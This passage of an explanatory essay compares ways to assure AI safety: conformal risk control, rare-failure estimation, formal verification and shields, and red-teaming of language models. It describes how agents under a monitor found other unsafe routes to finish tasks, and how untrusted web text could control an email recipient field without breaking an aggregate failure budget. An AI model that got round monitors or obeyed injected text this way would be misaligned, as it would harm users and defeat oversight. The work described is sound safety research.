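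(failures among the n examples + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The probability that the next answer is a failure is then at most α. The proof assumes that the n examples and the next answer are exchangeable, meaning that they are equally likely to have come in any order. Suppose the deployer could see all n + 1 answers and picked the highest τ that let through a share of failures of at most α. The next answer is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so it would be a failure with probability at most α. The actual rule adds 1 to the failure count, as if the next answer were sure to be a failure. The resulting threshold is never higher than the one picked by seeing all n + 1 answers, and a lower threshold can't cause more failures.

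With 999 examples and a target of 1 percent, the threshold can let through up to nine failures. A target of one in a million requires at least 999,999 examples, even if none of them is harmful. With fewer, no threshold qualifies and the chatbot has to withhold everything. A bound of one in a million with 95 percent confidence required three million clean trials. This method needs a third as many because its guarantee has no δ. The probability α is an average over the sets of examples the deployer might have collected and over the next answer. A deployer with an unlucky set may therefore have a filter that fails more often than α, and has no way to know whether it does.

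Angelopoulos and colleagues tested a program that outlines tumors in medical images, aiming for it to miss at most 10 percent of tumor pixels on average. They split the images at random 1,000 times, each time using 1,000 images to set the program's threshold and 781 to test it. The average miss rate was 9.87 percent, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If the results followed a bell curve, the measured rate was above 10 percent in about 45 percent of the splits, partly because of chance differences between test sets. That is consistent with a guarantee on the average, but it falls short of a bound claim. A limit of α on the average failure rate implies only that a filter has at most a 5 percent chance of failing more than 20α of the time.

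The method also tends to produce a failure rate close to the allowed maximum, as the best constrained policies do. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that, under some further conditions, the expected failure rate for yes-or-no failures is at least α − 2/(n + 1). A deployer who sets the maximum at 1 percent should expect a failure rate of about 1 percent, unless the chatbot would have failed less often than that without a filter.

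*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to guard AI agents that operate a phone by tapping and typing. A model scores each proposed action, and the system carries it out only if the score is below the threshold. On 150 tasks designed to invite harm, the harm rate was 4.4 percent with the guard and 3.6 percent for an unguarded agent called AutoGLM. The guarded agent handled 80 percent of the tasks correctly, and AutoGLM handled 44 percent. Feng and colleagues present this as a better balance between safety and usefulness. The result also shows that a system with a statistical safety guarantee can have a higher measured failure rate than one without.

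Feng and colleagues' budget limits harmful actions as a share of all the actions the agent proposes, including the ones the guard blocks. They explain a budget of 0.01 as allowing, on average, 1 percent of the agent's autonomous actions to be harmful, but if the guard blocks half of the proposed actions, up to 2 percent of those carried out could be harmful. The budget also applies to each action, not to each task. At 1 percent per action, a task with 50 independent actions has a 39 percent chance of at least one harmful action. Actions within a task are in fact correlated, so Feng and colleagues keep each stretch of a task together when they split their data.

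Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Aggregate Risk* that a guarantee for a whole tool call can average away failures in the rare fields that matter. When an agent sends an email, for example, text from an untrusted web page may reasonably affect the body, but it should never decide the recipient. If 10 of every 1,000 fields are recipients, an attacker could control every one of them without exceeding a failure budget of 1 percent. The paper proposes a separate threshold and budget for each kind of field, which requires collecting enough examples of each kind.

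Withholding answers also makes a model less useful, and *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) gives a lower limit on the share it must withhold. If a model is wrong with probability μ and at most a share α of the answers it gives may be wrong, it must withhold at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of all its answers. A model that is wrong 20 percent of the time must withhold about 16 percent of its answers to meet a target of 5 percent, even with a perfect detector of wrong answers. Real detectors also flag some correct answers, so the share is higher in practice.

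The guarantee also requires that failures never increase as the filter gets stricter. The share of false statements in a medical answer can break this rule, because a stricter filter might remove a true statement and keep a false one. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that when the rule is broken, their algorithm can miss its target by almost any amount. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) separates the proof into two steps. It first shows that the rule makes the algorithm stable, meaning roughly that one more example changes little, and then that stability is enough to control the risk. Algorithms that are stable for some other reason can therefore have a similar guarantee.

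In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) use a related argument to bound the expected loss of a new version of a system with evidence from the old one. They start with a policy whose expected loss is known to be at most α, and with records of what it did. They then cap how many times more likely a newly trained policy can be than the old one to take any action. They reweight the old records to estimate the loss under each cap, starting with the strictest, and relax the cap only while the estimate plus a worst-case allowance for the next action stays at or below α. The capped policy's expected loss is then at most α plus a term that depends on how much the cap would change if one record were different.

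This can spare a developer from starting over after every round of training, but the guarantee is again an average. Prinster and colleagues say it suits decisions about whether to deploy a policy across a population, and is less informative about a particular action in a particular situation. The guarantee also requires the mix of situations to stay the same.

### Estimating very rare failures

Ordinary sampling is wasteful when failures are rare, because nearly all the answers are harmless. Angell and colleagues had found harmful answers to 74 percent of requests by sampling repeatedly, compared with 1.6 percent without repeated sampling. They needed a more efficient way to measure how likely those answers were.

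They use importance sampling, which draws answers from a different model that misbehaves more often and then corrects for the difference. Let p(x) be the probability that the model under test gives answer x, and q(x) the probability that the unsafe model does. Let h(x) be 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. With k answers x₁, …, xₖ from the unsafe model, the estimated failure probability is

(1/k) · Σᵢ [p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)] · h(xᵢ).

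Suppose the unsafe model answers harmfully 10 percent of the time, and each harmful answer is 1,000 times as likely from it as from the model under test. About 50 of every 500 answers from the unsafe model will be harmful. Each counts as a thousandth of a failure, so the estimated failure rate for the model under test is 0.05/500, or one in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would need about 500,000 answers to find as many failures. The ratios vary in practice, which makes the method less efficient, but Angell and colleagues matched the results of ordinary sampling with one-tenth to one-twentieth as many answers.

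The estimate is correct on average as long as the unsafe model can produce every harmful answer that the tested model can, but it is not an upper limit. If the unsafe model rarely gives a certain kind of harmful answer, most samples will miss it and the estimate will usually be too low. Angell and colleagues could check their method only against 10,000 ordinary samples per request, which are unreliable for probabilities much below one in 10,000. Some of their estimates are far smaller, including one of five in a trillion. The method also needs access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on a closed model without the developer's help.

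Estimates for many individual prompts can help forecast the failure rate across prompts, though a single estimate does not give that rate. If F(τ) is the share of prompts whose failure probability is at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts is above τ is 1 − F(τ)ⁿ. Angell and colleagues estimated F from 30 percent of their 7,725 reworded requests and accurately predicted the worst cases among the rest. Because the split was random, both groups probably contained rewordings of the same requests, which makes prediction easier than it would be for new kinds of requests.

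The tree search that Nazeri and colleagues used avoids sampling error, but it gives only a lower bound on the failure probability. The bound is the total probability of the harmful answers the search finds, which unexplored branches can only increase. It needs no confidence level, but it does assume that the scorer labels those answers correctly.

A search that finds no failures gives a lower bound of zero on the failure probability, which is true of any model. Nazeri and colleagues searched for harmful answers from Phi-4 to a prompt about making an explosive. They got a lower bound of exactly zero at a temperature of 0.2 and about 4 in 10³⁴ at 0.4. Both searches considered only the ten most likely tokens at each step, and changing the temperature doesn't change which ten those are. So the harmful answers found at 0.4 were also possible at 0.2, but the search at 0.2 missed them.

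Getting an upper limit from the tree requires adding up the probabilities of harmless answers and subtracting the total from 1. For a limit of one in a million, the harmless answers would have to account for 99.9999 percent of the probability. Even with ten choices per token, a 128-token answer has up to 10¹²⁸ versions, so adding them up is feasible only if the model nearly always gives one of a few answers.

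The lower bound of 4 in 10³⁴ proves that failure is possible on that prompt, but it gives a deployer no practical reason for concern. A failure that rare would not be expected even once in a billion conversations a day over the age of the universe. But the true probability could be much higher, and only an upper bound can rule that out.

### Whether clean tests can support absence

No number of clean trials brings the upper limit down to zero. They can still make absence more probable for someone who already considers it possible. Suppose a system has a 50 percent chance of being perfect, and otherwise fails at a known rate r. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is perfect after n clean trials is

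1 / (1 + (1 − r)ⁿ).

If a system either never fails or fails in one of every 1,000 trials on average, then 3,000 trials without a failure raise the probability that it never fails from 50 to 95 percent. If the possible failure rate is instead one in a million, the same 3,000 trials raise that probability to only 50.07 percent, and reaching 95 percent takes three million. Trials without a failure are strong evidence against rates high enough that a failure would probably have occurred, but very weak evidence against much lower rates.

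The starting probability that the system never fails matters just as much. Someone who spreads their belief smoothly over all possible failure rates, with no extra weight on exactly zero, will still assign zero probability to a failure rate of exactly zero after any number of clean trials. The extra weight has to come from something other than testing.

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, consider a safety system with two channels. Channel A is conventional software that presumably contains faults, so its makers can claim only that it is reliable. Channel B is so simple, and has been analyzed so extensively, that its makers can plausibly claim it is perfect. *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues) defines perfection as never failing in a specific operating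 environment. Zhao and colleagues say that we can never be certain a system is perfect, and they use failure-free operation to update the probability that it is.

A probability of perfection is useful partly because it does not shrink with use. A bound of one failure per million uses allows an average of up to ten failures in ten million uses, while a system with a 95 percent chance of being perfect has at least a 95 percent chance of never failing, however long it runs. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* gives this lifetime freedom from failure as a reason to claim a probability of perfection.

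The other is that it makes two-channel systems easier to assess. Engineers can't simply multiply the failure rates of the two channels, because the same difficult situation may defeat both. But *Modeling the probability of failure on demand*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, describes a result that the probability of both channels failing is at most channel A's failure rate times the probability that channel B is imperfect. If A fails in one case out of 1,000 and B has a 1 percent chance of being imperfect, the probability that both fail is at most one in 100,000, even if an imperfect B would fail every time A does.

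A large language model is a poor candidate for channel B. It is not simple, and Nazeri and colleagues note that its chance of a harmful answer is rarely exactly zero. If it samples from its full range of tokens, the usual formula gives every token a positive probability, so any text is a possible answer. The reasonable starting probability that such a model is perfect is zero, so tests without failures can only lower the upper limit on its failure rate. A small separate program that blocks payments to any account the user has not approved would be a better candidate, because people could analyze all of it.

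## The case for proving that unsafe behavior cannot occur

Some people think that only an argument covering every case is enough for the gravest harms. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Bengio, Russell, Tegmark and co-authors, 2024) describes how to produce such an argument by building AI systems with "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees." Each guarantee needs a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the system affects the outside world, and the specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in the world model.

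Tegmark (2023), in *Provably Safe AI*, argues that guardrails are only attempts to prevent harm, which is not enough against a superintelligent adversary or a person who uses superintelligence to start a nuclear war or create a pandemic. He therefore wants a proof that the laws of physics make such harm impossible.

An average failure rate is little help against such an adversary, because it describes inputs drawn from D, while an attacker looks for inputs that cause failures. If a system fails on one input in a trillion, a tester would consider that rate very good, but an attacker who finds the input can use it repeatedly. A claim that unsafe behavior cannot occur covers that rare input as well.

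Some guarantees of this kind put a limit on the probability of unsafe behavior instead of showing that it cannot occur. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) also includes research on systems that meet their specification with some guaranteed probability. The limit comes from reasoning about a model instead of counting failures, so it could be as low as one in a trillion without anyone running three trillion trials.

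### A shield for a robot in a corridor

A robot stands in a corridor divided into cells. Cells 0 to 3 have a floor, and there is a drop from cell 4 on. "Forward" moves the robot one or two cells, and nobody can predict which. "Back" moves it one cell, except in cell 0, where a wall stops it. The specification is that the robot must never be in cell 4 or beyond.

A shield is a component that blocks any action after which failure could no longer be ruled out. An engineer builds one by working backward from the drop, first listing every action that could lead directly into it. In this corridor, those actions are "forward" in cells 2 and 3. If every action in a cell is on the list, a robot there may be unable to avoid the drop, so the engineer counts that cell as part of the drop and makes the list again. The process ends when a round adds no new cells. Here, "back" is safe in every cell, so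 one round is enough.

| Cell | "Forward" can end in | "Back" ends in | Actions the shield allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 or 2 | 0 | both |
| 1 | 2 or 3 | 0 | both |
| 2 | 3 or 4 | 1 | "back" |
| 3 | 4 or 5 | 2 | "back" |

The robot starts somewhere in cells 0 to 3, and every action that the shield allows there ends in cells 0 to 3, so the robot is still there after any number of steps. This proof holds for any policy. Even if the robot ran an enormous neural network that somebody had trained badly, or trained to jump, it would never fall.

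Even here, safety makes some tasks harder. If the robot needs to pick something up in cell 3, it can't go "forward" from cell 2, although that might well take it to cell 3. It has to go back to cell 1 and try "forward" from there, which works only if it moves two cells.

Sometimes the engineer needs more than one round. Suppose cell 3 slopes toward the drop, so a robot there slides over the edge whatever it does. In the first round, the engineer finds that cell 3 has no safe action and counts it as part of the drop. In the second, the engineer adds "forward" in cell 1 to the list of blocked actions, because it can end in cell 3. A filter that blocked only actions leading straight over the edge would let the robot enter cell 3, where no action is safe.

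If the floor of the level corridor were slippery enough that "forward" sometimes carried the robot three cells, the shield would still allow "forward" in cell 1. The robot could then slide to cell 4 and fall.

The proof correctly shows that a robot which moves one or two cells at a time never falls, but this robot sometimes moves three. If that happens on one "forward" in 1,000, and the robot makes 100 "forward" moves from cell 1 every day, it will fall about once every ten days. A day of testing beforehand would have had a 90 percent chance of showing nothing wrong. An engineer who knew about the slippery floor could repeat the calculation and get a shield that also blocks "forward" in cell 1.

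### Barrier functions

The corridor has only four safe cells, but a robot whose state consists of ten quantities, each with 100 possible values, has 10²⁰ states, which is too many to list. A barrier function replaces the list with a formula. It is a function B of the state that is zero or less in every starting state and greater than zero in every unsafe state. Whenever B is zero or less, it must also still be zero or less after the system's next action. By the same argument as for the corridor, no run then reaches an unsafe state.

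Take a car that approaches a wall at speed v, with a distance x still to go and brakes that can slow it at a rate b. A suitable function is

B = v²/(2b) − x,

which is the car's stopping distance minus the distance left. The driver may do anything while B is below zero, and a shield brakes fully when B reaches zero. At 10 meters per second, with brakes that take off 5 meters per second every second, the shield steps in 10 meters from the wall and the car stops just as it gets there. On a wet road that halves the braking, the same car hits the wall at about 7 meters per second. As in the corridor, the mathematics is right and the model is wrong.

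For complicated systems, people can rarely find such a function by hand, but they can train a neural network to serve as one. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis of a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), considers these neural certificates promising because checking one takes far less work than finding it. Nobody has to trust the training that produced a certificate, because a bad one will fail the check.

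### Probabilistic shields

Some shields allow a little risk. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) gives the agent a risk budget, which is the expected cost it may still incur from its present state onward. At each step, the policy proposes a probability and a share of the budget for every action. A learned critic estimates the lowest expected cost achievable after each action, and the shield raises any share below that estimate. If the total then exceeds the budget, the shield shifts just enough probability to the action the critic rates safest to bring the total back within budget.

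This method needs no model of the environment, which is an advantage over the corridor's shield. It guarantees an upper limit on expected cost throughout training, and that limit depends on how accurate the critic is.

Suppose the corridor robot is in cell 2 and about to make its last move. "Forward" moves it two cells one time in ten, causing a fall, and a fall counts as 1 against the budget of 0.05. An ordinary shield blocks "forward." A probabilistic shield allows it with probability one half, since 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, so the robot falls in 5 percent of such runs even though the critic is perfect and the shield works as designed. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use a similar example to show the drawback of an ordinary shield. With a budget of 0.5, their best policy takes the unsafe action half the time, while an ordinary shield would always block it. That is a good argument for probabilistic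 shields where some failures are tolerable. But they solve the same constrained problem as safety training, with a budget above zero, so their guarantee does not show that unsafe behavior cannot occur.

### Proving properties of neural networks

A shield works without examining the policy, but other researchers analyze the network itself and prove statements about a region of inputs. A typical proof shows that the network answers "stop sign" for every image within a small distance of a certain photograph. There are too many such images to test individually, so a verifier computes bounds on the output for the whole region at once.

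For example, a tiny network might take an input x between −1 and 1. One unit computes a = x + 1. Another computes b = max(0, x), a common operation called a ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The network outputs y = a − b, and the goal is to prove that y never exceeds 1.5.

The crudest method computes the range of each unit separately. Here a lies between 0 and 2 and b between 0 and 1, so y lies between −1 and 2. This range is correct but too wide to complete the proof, because the method ignores that a and b depend on the same x, and that a can reach 2 only when b is 1. Linear bound propagation keeps track of x. Since b is always at least x, the output is at most (x + 1) − x = 1, which completes the proof.

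In a large network these linear limits also become too loose. The verifier then splits the problem, for example into one case where the input to a ReLU is negative and another where it is positive. Within each case that ReLU is exactly linear, so the limits tighten. This procedure, called branch and bound, continues until the verifier has proved every case, found a counterexample or run out of time. If n ReLUs have inputs that could be either negative or positive, there can be up to 2ⁿ cases.

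Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report how 13 tools performed on thousands of verification problems. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 properties set for the largest network, VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Each property concerned one image and small changes to anywhere from one to all of its pixels, so every new image needs a separate proof.

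Language models are hard to verify because of their size and because they are transformers, a more complicated design. The competition's benchmark for vision transformers used networks with only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, and its proposers had reduced the number of layers to make verification feasible. α,β-CROWN still proved only 123 of 200 properties. Llama 3.2 3B, the small language model that Nazeri and colleagues tested, has about 40,000 times as many parameters as those networks.

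Proofs that cover a whole space of situations exist for much smaller networks. In one set of 12 problems, the goal was to determine whether neural certificates for control tasks, with two to six state variables and a few thousand parameters, were valid in every state within fixed limits. Three tools solved all 12, proving six certificates valid and finding counterexamples to the other six.

Networks that are easier to verify tend to be less accurate. On a standard set of small images, one network trained for verification classified 83.5 percent correctly. The verification tool α,β-CROWN could prove that 66.0 percent would still be classified correctly if every pixel changed by up to 2 brightness levels out of 255. A network trained to withstand changes of up to 8 levels classified 57.2 percent correctly, and the tool could prove that 35.5 percent would still be classified correctly under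 changes of that size.

Verifiers, like other programs, have bugs. The organizers counted at least one incorrect result from eight of the 13 tools, including one from the winner. A tool called ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties of the vision transformers, but the organizers counted ten of its results on other problems as incorrect. The vision transformer benchmark's proposers had removed most of the problems with known counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose a faulty verifier. Ladner and colleagues want every tool to eventually output a proof that a separate program can check.

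Building a verifier now takes much less work. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 problems in the main track, compared with the winner's 3,164, and gave no incorrect results. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

### Why harmful text is hard to specify

Nobody has a formula for harmful text like the one-line specification for keeping two aircraft apart. Whether text is harmful can depend on who uses it, since both a nurse and a poisoner can use the dose at which a medicine becomes dangerous. A user can also collect harmless answers from ten conversations and combine them into something harmful.

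In the competition, the safeNLP benchmark comes closest to this problem. Its sentences come from medical questions and from people asking whether they are talking to a robot. A language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, which a small network uses to put the sentence into one of two classes. For each sentence in the class of interest, the benchmark's proposers generated variants with the same meaning by adding typing errors, changing words and rephrasing. They then took the smallest 30-dimensional box that contains all the variants. The task is to prove that the network puts every point in the box in the right class.

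The two best tools settled all 1,080 problems, proving 418 properties and finding counterexamples to 662. Both numbers are hard to interpret, because the developer cares about what sentences mean and the tools check points in a box. A counterexample is a point in the box that may not correspond to any sentence. A proof covers every point in the box, but a rewording that nobody thought of may lie outside it.

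A developer could instead let a program define harm, such as a list of forbidden words or a second model that scores each answer, which makes proof easy. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks every answer with a judge and replaces any answer the judge rejects with a fixed reply the judge approves. This system never sends an answer that the judge rejects, whatever the user asks or the language model does. But if the judge is the short word list that Nazeri and colleagues used, instructions that avoid those words would pass. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining the judge is the main difficulty in practice.

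### Wrong specifications and wrong world models

Proofs still require trust, which Ammann expects to concentrate in the specifications and the assumptions around them as verification grows. Critics can reply that this makes matters worse, because a proof inspires confidence and a mistaken specification can look correct.

Some evidence for this worry comes from *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), which surveys 38 studies of ways to specify, verify and enforce safe behavior in agents built on language models. On one benchmark, only 24.8 to 34.2 percent of the models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the right meaning. Such translations usually have correct syntax, so a verifier would accept even the mistaken ones and could then prove the wrong thing.

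Advocates of proof answer that a specification is much shorter than the system it governs, so people can study it line by line. ARIA is funding tools to help them do this, for instance by pointing out hidden assumptions and odd cases. Engineers can also choose narrow specifications that are easy to write and understand, such as "This program never pays an account that the user has not approved."

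That answer is convincing for some of the grave harms but not for others. Stopping someone from stealing nuclear codes depends partly on specifying which programs may read which memory, and engineers know how to write that specification. Stopping someone from designing a pandemic requires specifying which biological knowledge is dangerous in whose hands, which raises the problem with text again.

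A proof about a world model may not hold in the real world if the model is inaccurate. The competition has the same problem. In one set of problems, tools must determine whether a controller keeps a small flying robot stable, but the robot's motion is computed by a small neural network trained to imitate the real equations. The best tools settled all 80 problems, but their proofs apply only to the network's approximation of the motion. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists sound abstractions of physical laws as a research goal and calls them "challenging to construct."

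One remedy is to use a more pessimistic model. If an engineer who isn't sure about the floor assumes that "forward" might move the robot up to three cells, the shield will be right on both dry and slippery floors, but the robot can now go forward only from cell 0. If the engineer assumes that the robot might slide any distance, it can never go forward.

One can also watch for signs that the model is wrong. Ammann's thesis includes this kind of monitoring, which compares observations with the model while the system runs. In the corridor, a slide from cell 0 to cell 3 does no harm, but it contradicts the model, so a monitor could stop the robot at that point. This helps only if the first long slide happens to begin in cell 0.

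The most successful remedy so far has been to work where the formal model closely matches the real system, mostly in software. Ammann cites HACMS, a programme of the US defense research agency DARPA. Its verified components, including seL4, the small core of an operating system, withstood sustained red-team attacks on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. Ammann adds that the effort needed to prove a system safe has historically scaled poorly with system size.

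### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Some critics argue that proof is impossible in principle. They usually cite Rice's theorem (1953), which concerns properties of a program's behavior rather than its code. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

Melo and colleagues use a proof by contradiction to explain why no verifier can always tell whether a program is safe. Suppose such a verifier existed. Someone could then write a program that runs the verifier on its own code, does something forbidden if the result is "safe," and behaves perfectly if the result is "unsafe." The verifier would be wrong in both cases, which contradicts the assumption that it is always right.

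*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) concludes from Rice's theorem that every nontrivial alignment property of a general enough AI is undecidable. It also concludes from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that a system may be safe even if its safety cannot be proved in a given mathematical framework.

These results rule out a verifier that gives the right answer for every program, but not one that sometimes returns "don't know." A cautious developer needs only the second kind, since the developer can decline to use any program without a proof. The results also don't prevent anyone from proving a particular program safe. For example, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it ever stops, but any programmer can see that a loop counting from one to ten does.

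Melo and colleagues draw the same conclusion. They recommend building systems from parts with proven properties, using operations that preserve those properties, instead of trying to align an arbitrary program afterward. They also want every system to be guaranteed to halt. An ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of operations on an input of fixed size, so whether it ever gives a forbidden output can be decided by trying every input. An agent that calls a language model in a loop may lose this property, but limiting the number of steps restores it.

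A decidable problem can still be infeasible to solve. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ prompts of 100 tokens, more than any computer could ever try. For the systems people build, the size of the problem is a much more serious obstacle than Rice's theorem.

A newer argument uses Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. A million zeros have low complexity, and the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity. Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, encodes an input, the system's output and the rules that the output must obey as a single string x. Write P(x) for the statement that the output obeys the rules, and K(x) for the complexity of x. Hasan proves that for any sound formal theory whose proofs a computer can list, and for all large enough n,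 the theory cannot prove any statement of the form

P(x) and K(x) > n.

The proof works by contradiction. If the theory could prove such a statement, a program could go through all possible proofs until it found one, and then print x. The program needs only the theory, the search procedure and the number n, so its length grows only as fast as the logarithm of n. For large n, the program would therefore be a description of x shorter than n, and the theory would have proved something false.

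The theorem shows that no fixed verifier can prove that a case is both compliant and above some level of complexity, because it cannot prove the complexity. Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify every compliant case above that level, but this doesn't follow. Suppose the only rule is that a robot's speed must stay below one meter per second, and a case consists of a million digits of random sensor noise, the rule, and a speed of 0.5 meters per second. A simple checker can read the speed and certify the case. It can't prove that the noise is complex, but safety doesn't require that proof.

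Hasan recommends that each output come with its own proof of compliance. This is sensible, and it means proving P(x) for one case at a time, which the theorem does not rule out.

### Blocking the unsafe steps of an agent

Agents that use tools look like good candidates for shields, because a rule about payments or file deletions is easier to write than a rule about text. Dantas and colleagues find that monitoring an agent's actions as it works is the most mature way to enforce such rules. In one study of household agents, monitoring reduced unsafe actions by 65 percent. But Dantas and colleagues find that its guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences, and that no existing system gives a formal guarantee for a whole task.

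In a study of agents that carry out transactions for customers, a monitor blocked 94 percent of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5 percent of their tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe ways to do them. Dantas and colleagues call this the "verifier tax."

One reason to prove that unsafe behavior cannot occur is that small risks per action add up. An agent that makes ten unsafe attempts in a task, each with a 6 percent chance of getting through, succeeds at least once in 46 percent of tasks. The sloping corridor suggests another reason, which is that a filter that looks one step ahead can leave an agent with no safe way to finish. The engineer who built the corridor's shield avoided this by working backward from the drop, which was possible only because the model listed every action and its consequences. Nobody has such a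 model of a customer service desk. Even in the corridor, the shield keeps the robot from falling but doesn't ensure that it finishes its work.

The 5 percent figure comes from a single study, and Dantas and colleagues give seven of the nine main findings in their survey the lowest certainty grade. Other agents and rules may do much better. But anyone who sells a monitor by citing how many unsafe actions it blocks should also report how many tasks end safely and correctly.

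### ARIA's change of plan

The UK government has put more money than most into this approach, through ARIA's £59 million *Safeguarded AI* programme. Under the programme's original thesis, from early 2024, ARIA planned to demonstrate advanced AI working in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through verifiable "gatekeepers."

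According to Ammann's thesis of May 2026, ARIA moved £18 million from fine-tuning machine learning models to verification tools because AI had advanced faster than it expected. Ammann also judges that a timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely, and the programme now focuses on making society more resilient. ARIA dropped a planned call for proposals on systems that combine software with physical processes and shifted its applications toward cybersecurity. It explains that the pace of progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available.

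The most ambitious version of the idea was to put a gatekeeper between a powerful AI and the world. The new plan is more modest, and is mainly to have AI agents write software and control systems that come with proofs. A verified program is safe to run, within the limits of its specification, even if nobody trusts the model that wrote it. But the proof doesn't cover anything else the model does.

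Progress on this narrower goal has been quick. *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025) reports that AI models asked to write programs with proofs of correctness succeeded 82 percent of the time in the programming language Dafny, 44 percent in Rust and 27 percent in Lean. The low figures are less worrying than they look because the checker rejects any proof that fails, so the user loses some time but doesn't run a faulty program by mistake. A chatbot that was right 27 percent of the time would be useless, because its users couldn't tell which answers to believe.

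How far proof can go depends on how much of a neural network's knowledge can be turned into a program. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* compares the problem to that of a physicist who could usually program a newly discovered method for steering a rocket, but could not write down exactly how they recognize their own mother. Tegmark conjectures that the share of knowledge that can be extracted grows as networks become more intelligent. If so, proof would become more useful for stronger systems, but any knowledge that could not be extracted would still have to run as a network.

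## The case for searching for failures: red-teaming language models

Nobody can list every harmful text in advance or know exactly what users will ask. Red-teamers therefore ask what a determined person can get a system to do, and they value an exercise for finding failures the developer didn't know about.

The term "red-teaming" comes from American war games, in which a red team played the enemy, and it reached AI through computer security. CSET, a Georgetown University center that studies security and new technology, reported in 2025 that people in AI use the term loosely and have no agreed best practices for red-teaming.

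### How an exercise runs

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal et al., 2024) describes how OpenAI red-teams its models and systems with outside experts. Staff begin with a threat model, which sets out who might cause what harm and to whom, and use it to decide which experts to recruit. For GPT-4 they prioritized areas such as the natural sciences and cybersecurity, and for the image generator DALL-E 3 they prioritized misinformation and bias.

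They then choose which version of the system to test. Testing a version without safeguards shows what the model can do, but not how the finished product will behave. Testing the released product does show this, but only once the public is already using it.

The testers receive instructions and access to the model, which may be through the ordinary product or an API. They record each prompt and answer, the kind of harm, how serious it is and why they think so. Staff decide whether each finding shows a violation of an existing policy or calls for a new one.

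Finally, staff turn some of the findings into tests they can repeat with little effort. For DALL-E 3, they had GPT-4 write many more prompts like those the red-teamers had found. A classifier then checked whether the system refused or adequately rewrote the prompts that broke the rules.

A red team's early choices limit what it can find. CSET compares the problem to a bank that hires people to test its security. Lockpicks are useful for testing the doors, but they would look suspicious on someone trying to talk their way past the staff. If the tools don't match the bank's priorities, the testers may miss weaknesses and leave the bank with a false sense of security.

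### Two studies from 2022

Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic paid 324 crowdworkers to try to make an AI assistant behave badly (*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, 2022). The workers made 38,961 attempts. At each turn, the assistant offered two answers and the worker picked the more harmful one. This gave the worker two chances to catch a failure and produced training data. After each attempt, the worker rated its success from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful).

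Anthropic used the workers' choices to train a model that scores how harmful an answer is, and then used reinforcement learning to train assistants to give answers with better scores. Larger assistants trained this way were harder to attack than smaller ones, but size made no clear difference for assistants without this training. All of them still gave some harmful answers.

The results depended heavily on the people involved. About 50 workers made roughly 80 percent of the attempts. Reviewers who rated a sample of 1,000 conversations often disagreed about which attacks had succeeded. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.32, or 0.49 when the ratings were reduced to yes or no. The data also lacked some successful kinds of attack that Anthropic's own staff had found, and no worker asked for a harmful program, although the models had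 learned from computer code.

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), a DeepMind paper, automated the search for failures. One language model wrote test questions, the chatbot under test answered them, and a classifier picked out the offensive answers. The chatbot gave offensive answers to 18,444 of the half a million questions, or 3.7 percent.

Perez and colleagues then trained the question-writing model to provoke offensive answers, and its success rate rose above 40 percent. But 78 percent of its questions now contained the same word. A high success rate can therefore come from finding one weakness thousands of times, which does little to reveal other weaknesses. They warn against expecting such a search to find every failure.

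### What one failure settles

The strongest argument for red-teaming is that a single reproduced failure proves the behavior exists and disproves any claim of absence that covers the input that triggered it. This holds regardless of how the tester found the input, how rarely users would send it, or how many earlier tests found no failure. The tester also doesn't need the representative sample required for a statistical bound or the model of the system required for a proof.

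The tester does have to rule out a scoring mistake. According to Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, if a procedure has probability ε of reporting a failure for a system incapable of one, a reproduced failure multiplies the odds that the system is capable of it by about 1/ε. If the error rate is one in a hundred, the odds rise by a factor of about 100.

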